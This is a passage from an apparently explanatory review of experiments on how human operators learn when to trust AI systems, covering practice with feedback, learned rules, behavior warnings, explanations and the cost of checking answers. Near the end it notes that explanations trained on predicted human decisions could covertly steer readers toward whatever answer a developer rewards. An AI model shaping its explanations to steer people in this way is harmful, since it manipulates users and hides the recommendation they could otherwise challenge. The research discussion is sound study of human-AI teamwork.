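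The document and the practice round also led to different habits. Eight of the people who had read the document said they needed a round or two before they could use the information in it. They tended to leave all the danger to the other aircraft. This safe strategy typically earned about 1,300 points (600 for the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft), but it ruled out the bonus for finishing early because the computer could not identify all the weapons alone in the time available. People who had flown a practice round were more willing to use automatic mode. Six people in the other groups were reluctant to use it because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment when points were at stake. The practice group also reported more effort and frustration.

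Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free exploration. They did not test this combination, but it fits their observations, since participants learned about the aircraft's design from the document and learned what automatic mode was good for by trying it.

General knowledge of AI did not clearly help. Among the prepared participants, those with AI or machine learning experience averaged 1.45 on the quiz, while those without it averaged 2.11. The researchers suggest that the more experienced participants expected this aircraft to behave like other systems they knew. The pattern was weak, and in the group that knew only the commands, participants with experience scored higher.

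### Practising how much to check

Operators can also practise a way of working. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had people collect evidence about ships' movement patterns, with a machine learning aid available. People doing such tasks tend to decide on too little evidence and use automated help at the wrong times, so the researchers first required participants to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid. Participants then chose for themselves how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

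Once participants were free to choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still performed better than in trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues conclude that briefly experiencing a good strategy can improve later decisions. Some of the improvement presumably came from simply having the aid, since the comparison was with unaided trials. The participants' partial return to old habits as soon as the requirement ended is also a warning.

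For sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends a similar approach, in which clinicians make their own assessment first, practise on simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI advice, and pause when the AI's output conflicts with what they find at the bedside. Planted errors would be useful because an operator of a very accurate system may work for months without seeing an error, while a trainer can show her ten in an afternoon. The trainer would then have to make clear that errors are much rarer in real use, or the operator might become too ready to override the system. Medical schools have started to try such exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then used a web application with a built-in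 chatbot.

### Rules that people work out themselves

A rule such as "do not trust the software on portable films" could save an operator from learning where the software fails through her own mistakes. One way to teach such a rule is to show people well-chosen examples and let them work it out. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tried this with a simulated AI that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest.

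Participants answered nine teaching questions. After each, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and the words most typical of that group of questions. They then wrote a lesson, ideally of the form "the AI is good at music" or "the AI is bad at soccer". In the test, they could answer each of 15 new questions themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer, so they had to rely on what they had learned.

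Only 25 of the 50 participants wrote the right lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good only at musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. With a simpler method of choosing and presenting examples, only 14 of 50 participants wrote the right lessons.

The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. People with the right lessons averaged 62.8, and those with wrong lessons averaged 53.5. The lessons may not have caused all of this difference, since people who read carefully enough to find the pattern probably answer questions better too. Some people with the right lessons also failed to act on what they had written. Answers to the questions they handed over to the AI averaged 53.4, but would have scored 100 if they had handed over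 only questions on its good topics.

Overall, the 50 participants who had nine lessons on when to trust the AI scored 58.2. People who had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding scored about the same, at 57.6.

### How IntegrAI finds the rules

Since half the learners could not find the rules, the next step was an algorithm to find the rules for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents one called IntegrAI, which has five steps.

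Researchers first record how people answer without the AI, and when they choose to use its answer if it is available. For a task in which people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, the team collected both kinds of decision on 400 images, then trained statistical models to estimate what people would do on the rest.

Second, the algorithm looks for *regions*, groups of similar cases in which people's present habits cost them accuracy. It represents each image as a long list of numbers, arranged so that similar images have similar lists. A region is everything within a certain distance of a central point. For each possible region, the algorithm considers two rules, "use the AI's answer" and "ignore the AI", and calculates how many mistakes each would prevent. This is the *gain*:

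G(N, R, R₀) = Σ [ℓ(yᵢ, H under R₀) − ℓ(yᵢ, H under R)], summed over every case i in region N

Here R₀ is the person's current habit of using or ignoring the AI, R is the proposed rule, and yᵢ is the correct answer. H is the person's final answer, and ℓ is the loss for that answer, which can be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Suppose a region contains ten images of wet streets at dusk. A driver working alone would misjudge images 1 and 2, while the AI misjudges images 3 to 7. She currently accepts the AI's answer on images 3, 4 and 5 and answers the others herself.

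| What she does | Images she gets wrong | Mistakes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her present habits | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | – |
| Always ignores the AI | 1, 2 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Always uses the AI | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

The algorithm would choose "ignore the AI" for this region. It keeps a region only if the gain is large enough, the region is neither tiny nor huge, and the same action suits most of the cases in it. It then looks for the next region and calculates gains for a person who already follows the rules found so far, so a rule that repeats an earlier one adds no gain. If two regions overlap and their rules conflict, the majority decides.

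The gain from training depends on the person as well as the AI. If the driver already ignored the AI on wet streets at dusk, teaching her to do so would make no difference, however often the AI failed there. The calculation also assumes that she would recognise those conditions and follow the rule every time.

Third, a language model receives captions for 15 images inside the region and five outside it, and writes a one-sentence description that should fit only those inside. Fourth, the algorithm tests the description by finding the image outside the region that fits it best and the image inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples and has the model write a new description. In the paper's illustration, the region consists of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentions the highway, the night and the weather but not the absence of cars. The algorithm then finds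 a counterexample, a busy city street at night, and after two rounds the description specifies a clear and uncongested highway.

In the last step, teaching, participants first see a card with the AI's inputs, training data and accuracy on several kinds of image. They then complete one lesson for each region. In each lesson, they judge an image, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then see the region's description, the recommended action, both accuracy rates and a gallery of similar images. At the end, they repeat the lessons for any images they got wrong.

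### Better at traffic lights, no better at exams

On the traffic-light task, people alone were right 78.5% of the time and the AI alone 79.0%. People who used the AI without the lessons scored 77.2%, and those who had taken the lessons scored 82.6%. The 5.4-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). The trained group also achieved *complementary performance*, meaning the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

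It is less clear that the rules produced this gain. IntegrAI's descriptions of the ten regions were vague and overlapped heavily. One covered city streets and highways "with typical traffic conditions and without severe weather conditions", and another covered city streets and highways "with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage". A driver looking at an ordinary street could not tell which description applied, so she could hardly have followed a different rule for each.

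Another group practised on example images with feedback but received no region descriptions or recommendations. A different algorithm chose their examples. They scored 80.4%, which is not significantly better than the score of people who had no lessons. It is 2.2 points below the full method's score, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Practice with feedback may therefore account for much of the improvement.

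In the second task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which also gave a one-sentence explanation. People alone scored 52.8% and the AI alone scored 72.9%. With the AI, participants scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons had little to add because the AI was much more accurate than people, and because its explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already tell when to be careful.

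Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, offer another reason. A person may learn that the AI is bad at a subject and still not know the answer to a question. If the question has four options and the AI's choice is probably wrong, she still has three to choose from. The researchers therefore measured whether people could tell when to use the AI, not whether they answered correctly.

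The lessons were repeated with 20 participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Eighteen became better at anticipating the AI's failures. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, usually considered a large effect. But the participants judged the same 20 questions before and after the lessons, and the study had no untaught comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

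The lessons also made people worse on some subjects. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not fit well. They had trouble recognising which cases a rule covered, much as people had when they wrote wrong lessons for themselves.

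### Warnings attached to the case

An operator does not need to remember which cases a warning covers if the warning appears beside those cases. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, tested such warnings with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The warnings, called *behavior descriptions*, tell people how accurate a system is on a particular kind of case but do not explain individual outputs.

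The AI was simulated, and the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right 95% of the time on 20 of them. The other ten were of two kinds, on which it was right 40% and 20% of the time. One group of participants saw a warning with each of these ten items.

People who had the AI and the warnings did significantly better than people with no AI at identifying birds and spotting fake reviews, but not at classifying satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate alone. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without warnings in any of the tasks. The warnings helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People with no AI could tell them apart, while people who saw only the AI's answers often accepted the wrong one, and adding the warning restored accuracy.

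The warnings did not improve participants' accuracy on the hotel reviews they covered. The AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Each review was either genuine or fake, so choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time. The researchers think participants did not know what to do with the information. Telling them to choose the opposite answer might have helped more than giving them an accuracy rate, at least when there are only two possible answers.

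Participants who got warnings on some reviews relied more on the AI for reviews without warnings, where it was usually right. Warnings on some cases can thus reassure people about the rest, which is useful only if the developer has found most of the AI's weak spots. Participants with warnings also improved by about 0.6 percentage points per item on reviews and 0.3 on birds, so they seem to have needed practice to use even one-sentence warnings.

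Mozannar and colleagues also tried showing their rules beside each case, with less success. On the traffic-light task, people who had taken the lessons scored 79.9% with these reminders and 82.6% without them. Reminders are less useful when the rule is vague, and "various city streets" is a much vaguer category than "woodpeckers".

### How long the benefit lasts

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of teaching them, and none reports a second test weeks or months later. Two give some idea of what might happen by then. The ship trackers partly returned to their earlier behavior as soon as they could choose, and the surveillance players who had no preparation caught up with those who did within four rounds. The airline pilots who still knew when to expect trouble after 18 months had used the automation regularly throughout.

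Rules about a particular system also go out of date when the system changes. Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to judge whether an error pattern is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of all the system's errors that fit the pattern. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers divided by right ones among the cases that fit it. They set a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means the system is wrong in at least one in three of those cases.

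On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, five types of problem met this standard for GPT-3.5, and together they accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one type did for the newer GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2%. An operator who had learned the five rules for GPT-3.5 would have found at least four of them out of date after switching to GPT-4o. As a system improves, operators have fewer rules to memorize, but those rules cover a smaller share of its errors.

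Developers can reissue warnings with each update, as Cabrera and colleagues suggest, but operators then have to unlearn the old ones. General AI literacy doesn't depend on the details of one version, so it stays useful after an update better than warnings do, but a radiologist can't learn from it whether the new version still has trouble with portable films.

Operators' skill at the task itself would still apply after any update, but they keep it only by using it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* lists *deskilling*, the loss of manual skills as automation expands, as a recognized risk, and calls for training that maintains those skills. It also reports that AI seems to help less experienced operators most. These operators still need to practice the task themselves.

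Skill at the task seems to be one of the better protections against wrong advice, though far from a complete one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

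Those readers presumably gained much of their experience by reading mammograms without AI. If trainees see the software's answer before looking for themselves, they may take longer to reach that level or never reach it. None of the experiments here followed trainees long enough to find out. The lung radiologists in the US hospital kept in practice because they searched every scan themselves before opening the software's result, but this meant the software saved them no searching.

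## Experience and explanations compared

Practice with feedback is one way to help operators understand an AI system, and built-in explanations are another. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that tested both on the same system. In it, 280 Mechanical Turk workers predicted the behavior of Vicki, a visual question-answering model, which answers written questions about pictures. Each worker got one question, such as "Is it raining?", paired with 100 pictures. Some predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted which of its 1,000 possible answers it would give.

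No worker saw Vicki's answer before predicting it. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, explains that anyone who saw both the picture and the answer could easily tell whether the answer was right. The experiment therefore measured how well people could predict the system's answers, not how well they could verify or override them.

The first 50 pictures were for practice and the last 50 were the test. Workers in the feedback groups found out after each practice prediction what Vicki had done, but nobody got feedback during the test.

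| | Will Vicki be right? | What exactly will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers after practice with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

The repeated guess was "correct" for one task and Vicki's most common answer to the question for the other. Workers without feedback did worse than the repeated guess at predicting exact answers because they did not know which answers Vicki gave most often. For example, when asked what time it was, Vicki tended to answer "daytime" rather than give a clock time. After practice, workers beat the repeated guess by about 20 points, so they had learned which kinds of picture led to which answers as well as Vicki's most common answers.

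Some workers also saw one of three explanations. One was a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers, with the answers hidden. The other two were heat maps showing which parts of the picture influenced the answer, and one of these maps also highlighted words in the question. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference, whether workers got feedback throughout, only during practice, or never.

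The confidence bars probably failed because they contained little useful information. A simple cut-off on Vicki's confidence predicted its failures with only 60% accuracy, hardly better than always guessing "correct". The heat maps contained more information. A small neural network that used them together with the question reached 73%, but it had trained on a large set of examples, while the workers had 50. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

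The 280 participants were split across two tasks and many combinations of feedback and explanation, so the groups were small. The benefit from feedback was large enough to show up anyway, but a modest benefit from explanations could have gone unnoticed.

### What an old model can show

Vicki was a good model for 2016, but it was right only about 62% of the time on a standard test, compared with 83% for people. It often settled on an answer after only half the question. When asked the colour of a small object, it might give the main colour in the picture instead. It often answered "2" to questions beginning "How many". It also could not reject questions that made no sense, so if asked the colour of an umbrella in a picture without one, it would still give a colour.

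These habits made Vicki unusually easy to learn. It was wrong on about two in five pictures in the right-or-wrong task, so a worker saw around 20 errors during practice. An operator who practised on 50 cases with a very accurate system might see none. Workers also dealt with the same question 100 times, unlike most users of a language model. The gains from feedback are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what operators of present systems can expect. The experiment still shows that people can build a useful mental model of a neural network without information about its internal workings.

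The result for explanations is also limited. It covers heat maps and confidence bars but not written reasoning, and better heat maps may do more. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) showed people 100 pictures and questions along with a model's top answers and their probabilities. Half of the participants also saw heat maps. After every four pictures, participants ranked how well the model handled questions about actions, attributes, objects and counting.

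With the newer of two models, the correlation between people's rankings of four kinds of question and the true ranking ended at 0.92 for those who saw heat maps and 0.61 for those who did not. With the older model, the figures were 0.81 and 0.76. The newer model's maps may have helped more because they covered whole objects, while the older model's were more scattered. However, each group had only ten people, and part of the newer model's large gap comes from the surprisingly low score of the group without maps. Ranking four kinds of question is also a much coarser task than predicting a single failure. Heat maps may help people learn what a system is generally good at even if people cannot use the maps to predict what it will do next.

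### Explanations and accurate decisions

Researchers have more often tested whether explanations help people make the right decision. Many early studies found that they did, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. As with the car buyers, simply agreeing with such an AI more often would have made people more accurate.

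The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. They recruited 1,626 workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short written argument for an answer to the logic question.

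On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced its answer scored 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement on any of the three tasks, even when a researcher had chosen the highlighted passages by hand. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people did about five points better on the AI's mistakes when they saw an explanation. The researchers suspect that the AI's mistakes on that task were easy to see.

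People's opinions of the AI did not match these results. For beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw hand-picked explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. When the AI was unsure, the explanations also gave the case for the other answer.

After each review, participants also learned whether they were right. The experiment therefore shows that explanations add little for people who already have a confidence score and regular feedback. An operator who has neither might gain more from an explanation, or might be misled by it more often because nothing corrects her.

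Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern across a much larger set of studies in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither an explanation nor a confidence score made a significant difference.

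The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In one of their examples, the experiments on behavior descriptions, people alone identified 81% of the birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

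This finding about explanations is weaker evidence than a randomized test would provide, because it compares experiments that differed in many other ways. It also averages over many kinds of explanation, from heat maps to written arguments, so some helpful kinds may cancel out some harmful ones. Results varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few to test whether explanations help with particular types of AI. Most of the experiments predate the wide use of language models that write out their reasoning.

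### When reasoning crowds out knowledge

Written reasoning is more persuasive than a heat map. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how written reasoning affects people who know something the AI does not. They had 752 people play hiring managers with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined who was a good hire. Participants worked out what mattered from ten past hiring decisions.

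For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, the same information the AI had. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also watched a short version of the reasoning appear on the screen, and a third watched a long version.

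Once they had the extra rating, participants who didn't see the reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions, compared with 81.3% for those who saw the short version and 81.7% for those who saw the long version. Knowing the candidate's personality fit raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 points in the short-version group and 15.0 points in the long-version group.

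"Crowds out" is therefore a strong term, since people kept more than four fifths of the benefit of what they knew. The true loss may be even smaller. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the first 20 candidates and the next 20. Seeing the AI's reasoning had modestly improved accuracy on the first 20, when people were right to rely on the AI, so there was less room for improvement on the next 20. But the agreement figures support the researchers' interpretation. After learning that the AI lacked the most important rating, people who had not seen its reasoning reduced their agreement by 11.5 points, while the other groups reduced theirs by about nine.

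Participants got no feedback, and none was hiring for a real job. A professional might have more confidence in what she knows. Still, the result matters for operators such as the child-welfare screener who knew that a father was in jail, because people made less use of this kind of knowledge after seeing the AI's reasoning.

Professional experience does not necessarily help people judge AI decisions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time. Adding written reasoning to the suggestions led people to accept more of the wrong ones and reject fewer of the right ones, with no significant effect on accuracy. It also slowed them down, from about six or seven seconds per case to between 10 and 12.

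The tutors resisted wrong advice better than the others, but they also rejected more good advice and were less accurate overall (71.2% against 74.7%). They had been no better than the others at this task without the AI. Their experience seems to have made them more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at judging when to, at least as measured against the correct answers set by two senior tutors and a learning scientist.

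In both experiments, showing the reasoning mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's answer. A designer who measured only agreement or trust would have counted this as a success.

### Evidence instead of explanation

People who can see both an explanation and the evidence behind an answer seem to prefer the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people used an AI fact-checker on eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate the energy it took to build. The AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty, and it was wrong on half of the claims. Participants could open the two documents it had based each verdict on. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third saw no real explanation. Participants then chose whether to use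 the verdict or do more research.

| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's correct verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used its wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

All three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The first two rows differ by 37 to 39 points in each group. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict. Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanation in 51.8%. Only three people never opened a document.

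Participants often described the explanations as useful summaries. Those who had an explanation opened fewer documents without becoming noticeably worse at spotting errors. Some also compared the explanation with the documents and caught mistakes in the AI's logic.

Participants could open the documents beside the verdict with one click, which made them unusually easy to use. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. Participants were also told that the documents were reasonably reliable, but not where they came from. Some looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents that contained statistics, which are easy to include in a misleading document. Because every group had the documents, the experiment shows only that explanations added little when people already had documents to consult, not how much the documents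 improved their decisions.

People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. These correlations were small and do not show whether trust led people to skip the documents or reading the documents reduced their trust.

People may also not read an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI that was right 73% of the time. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

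This was less careless than it sounds, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen, so they had little reason to read on. People spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them. Their accuracy also rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the advice, almost exactly matching the AI's own.

### The cost of checking

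*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiments with beer reviews and logic questions, argue that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it helps her verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

In their main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding a path might take several minutes, but a person can follow the drawn one with a finger in seconds, and the answer is right if the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A person can also quickly check the AI's answer that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm if it comes with a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so. Checking takes longer when the AI calls a film review positive and highlights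 the sentence "Right from the start the special effects wowed me". The highlight may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the review could still end by calling the film terrible. The person has to read the whole review to find out, as she would have done without the AI.

The saving is easy to calculate. Let S be the time it takes to solve a problem alone, V the time it takes to check the AI's answer, and p the probability that the answer is right. Someone who checks first and solves the problem herself only if the answer fails will need V + (1 − p) × S on average. This is less than S whenever

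V < p × S

An operator can check the AI's answer first and solve the problem herself only when the answer is wrong. If solving takes ten minutes, checking takes one, and the AI is right 70% of the time, she needs four minutes on average instead of ten. If checking takes eight minutes, she needs eleven on average and would do better to ignore the AI.

Reliable checking also makes even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. If she can always tell whether the AI's answer is correct, she accepts its correct answers and solves the rest herself, so together they are right in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of cases. This assumes that the AI's successes are unrelated to hers.

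Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published studies. In 24, they judged that the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three, they did, but they also did so without the explanation. In the remaining five comparisons, Fok and Weld judged that the explanation did allow verification, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed the better of the two alone.

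The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. All five successes were also on mazes or questions with definite answers, which differ in many ways from predicting who will commit another crime. A stronger test would vary the effort of checking within one task. Fok and Weld propose one in which the AI has to identify the closest of three exits from a maze. They expect that drawing the shortest path to the exit it chooses would not help, because people would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two. They expect that drawing all three paths would help.

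Some of the newer experiments bear on their argument. The fact-checkers read documents that they could open with one click, while most people in earlier studies did not follow links, which suggests that small amounts of effort strongly affect whether people check. The explanations in the fact-checking experiment also seem to have made checking easier, since people opened fewer documents, but people did not become better at recognising errors. When people are already willing to check, making it easier may save time without improving accuracy.

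An easy check is also not enough if the evidence cannot settle the question. The breast radiologists could look at a marked spot in seconds, but the image often did not show whether the tissue was malignant. The person checking must also know enough to recognise a right answer. When an outcome depends partly on chance, as with loan repayment or crime, no explanation can verify a prediction about it.

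Fok and Weld conclude that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. This is true of most tasks they list, but researchers chose those tasks, often because data were available, and they are not a representative sample of the work people do with AI. Programmers can check code by running it, and accountants can check a total by recalculating it. Language models now do much work of this kind.

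The claim that explanations help only through verification is harder to accept. A heat map can reveal an obvious fault, for example by highlighting something outside the lungs in a scan for lung cancer. Fok and Weld accept this but think it rarely helps. The AI can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, as with the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, and the person may then reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem herself.

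Their theory also implies that an explanation of a single decision need not be faithful to how the AI reached it. If an AI solved the maze by some unknown method and then drew a valid path, the drawing would be just as useful. They grant that faithful explanations may help people learn what a system can do over many cases. An operator choosing between the two kinds of explanation therefore has to know whether she wants to check a current output or predict future ones.

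### Explanations that teach the task

Explanations can also improve people's skill at the work itself. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that most explanations do this poorly because they give reasons for the AI's answer without accounting for what the person was likely to think. Someone who would have chosen a different answer wants to know why it is worse than the AI's, and a *contrastive explanation* addresses that question.

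The researchers tested the idea on choosing the best of seven kinds of exercise for imaginary people. Untrained people choose correctly about 30% of the time. The system had four parts:

- One model chose an exercise, using weights learned from an expert's choices for how much fitness, goals and preferences matter.
- Another model, trained on ordinary people's choices, predicted the wrong answer that a person was most likely to give.
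- A third component compared the two exercises and found where they differed.
- A language model turned those differences into a few sentences.

The system recommended Pilates to a woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed everything that made Pilates suitable for her. A contrastive explanation compared Pilates with resistance training, which might build muscle better but would do less for her flexibility.

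The analysis included 628 people. Each did five cases alone, 14 with one version of the system or with no AI, and then five more alone. The AI was right in ten of the 14. With scores on the first five cases taken into account, people who had seen contrastive explanations did significantly better on the last five than those who had seen ordinary ones. The two groups were about equally accurate while using the AI, so the gain in learning did not come with worse decisions.

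These people became better at the task itself, whereas IntegrAI's lessons taught people about one AI. But the final test came in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether people retained what they learned. It is also unclear how much the learning depended on predicting people's mistakes, because contrasting the AI's answer with a randomly chosen exercise taught people somewhat less, but the difference was only marginally significant.

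The researchers also tested a version that asked people for their own answer before explaining why the AI's was better. Accuracy and learning did not differ significantly, but people felt less competent and less free to choose. A department that wants its trainees to look before consulting the software may find that they dislike working in that order, even if it does them no harm.

### Explanations trained on people's decisions

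In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes the faithfulness and plausibility of an explanation from its *utility*, or whether it helps people achieve their goals. Developers usually train language models to give correct answers or responses that people like, but Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one directly for utility in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*.

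Their main task was deciding whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The explanations listed things to look for, such as informal language or neatly balanced phrases, without stating an answer. The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had read posts with ordinary explanations of this kind. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

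The researchers used these decisions to train a small model that estimates how people will judge a given post after reading a given explanation. They then had a language model write eight explanations for each post and rewarded it according to

r = log q

where q is the estimated probability that a reader will decide correctly. The logarithm penalizes very misleading explanations most. A fall in q from 0.2 to 0.1 costs about six times as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

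In a randomized test of recognising AI-written posts, with 1,277 new participants, people who saw these explanations were right 63.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.2% to 65.3%). Those who saw only the post scored 50.2%, and groups with five other kinds of explanation scored between 51.2% and 55.2%. One of those five kinds came from a model trained on nearly 19,000 human preferences between explanations, and people who saw it did no better than those who saw only the post. In a second test, on whether a Democrat or a Republican had given a speech in the US Congress, the new method raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%.

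These are large improvements on tasks where the explanation could not prove the answer, which counts against the view that explanations help only by letting people verify the answer. But the explanations may have worked largely by hinting at the AI's verdict. When the post was AI-written, 81.4% of the new explanations pointed to features that suggest AI writing, compared with fewer than 40% for every other method. A reader could do well by following these hints without learning anything about the post. No group saw only the AI's verdict, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped beyond hinting at it. A language model acting as a participant scored 76.4% even with the ordinary explanations, so a plain verdict from a good model might have helped people more than the hints did.

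If readers follow the hints, they will also follow them when the AI is wrong. The same training could steer people towards any answer a developer chose to reward. They would see only a list of things to look for, with no recommendation to challenge.

The method also requires thousands of decisions on cases with known answers. Shu and colleagues had these because they knew who had written each post. A bank could train such explanations only on the loan applicants it had accepted.

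## Whether being able to predict a system is enough

People who practised with Vicki learned to predict its answers without any information about its workings. If operators can learn what a system will do without learning why, they may not need the reasons to use it responsibly. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, defends this view for weapons, where a mistake can kill. The argument has three premises:

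1. Using a weapon responsibly requires knowing when it will work and when it will not, and acting on that knowledge.
2. Training and close teamwork with a particular system can provide this knowledge.
3. Explanations mainly help the people who design and repair systems, and they may give users false assurance.

Wood concludes that armed forces should care more about pairing each system with people who know it well than about making it explainable. Wood assumes that the forces act in good faith, test their weapons seriously, and set them to spare doubtful targets even if some enemies escape. Wood also leaves aside weapons that keep learning during use.

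### Knowing when a weapon will work

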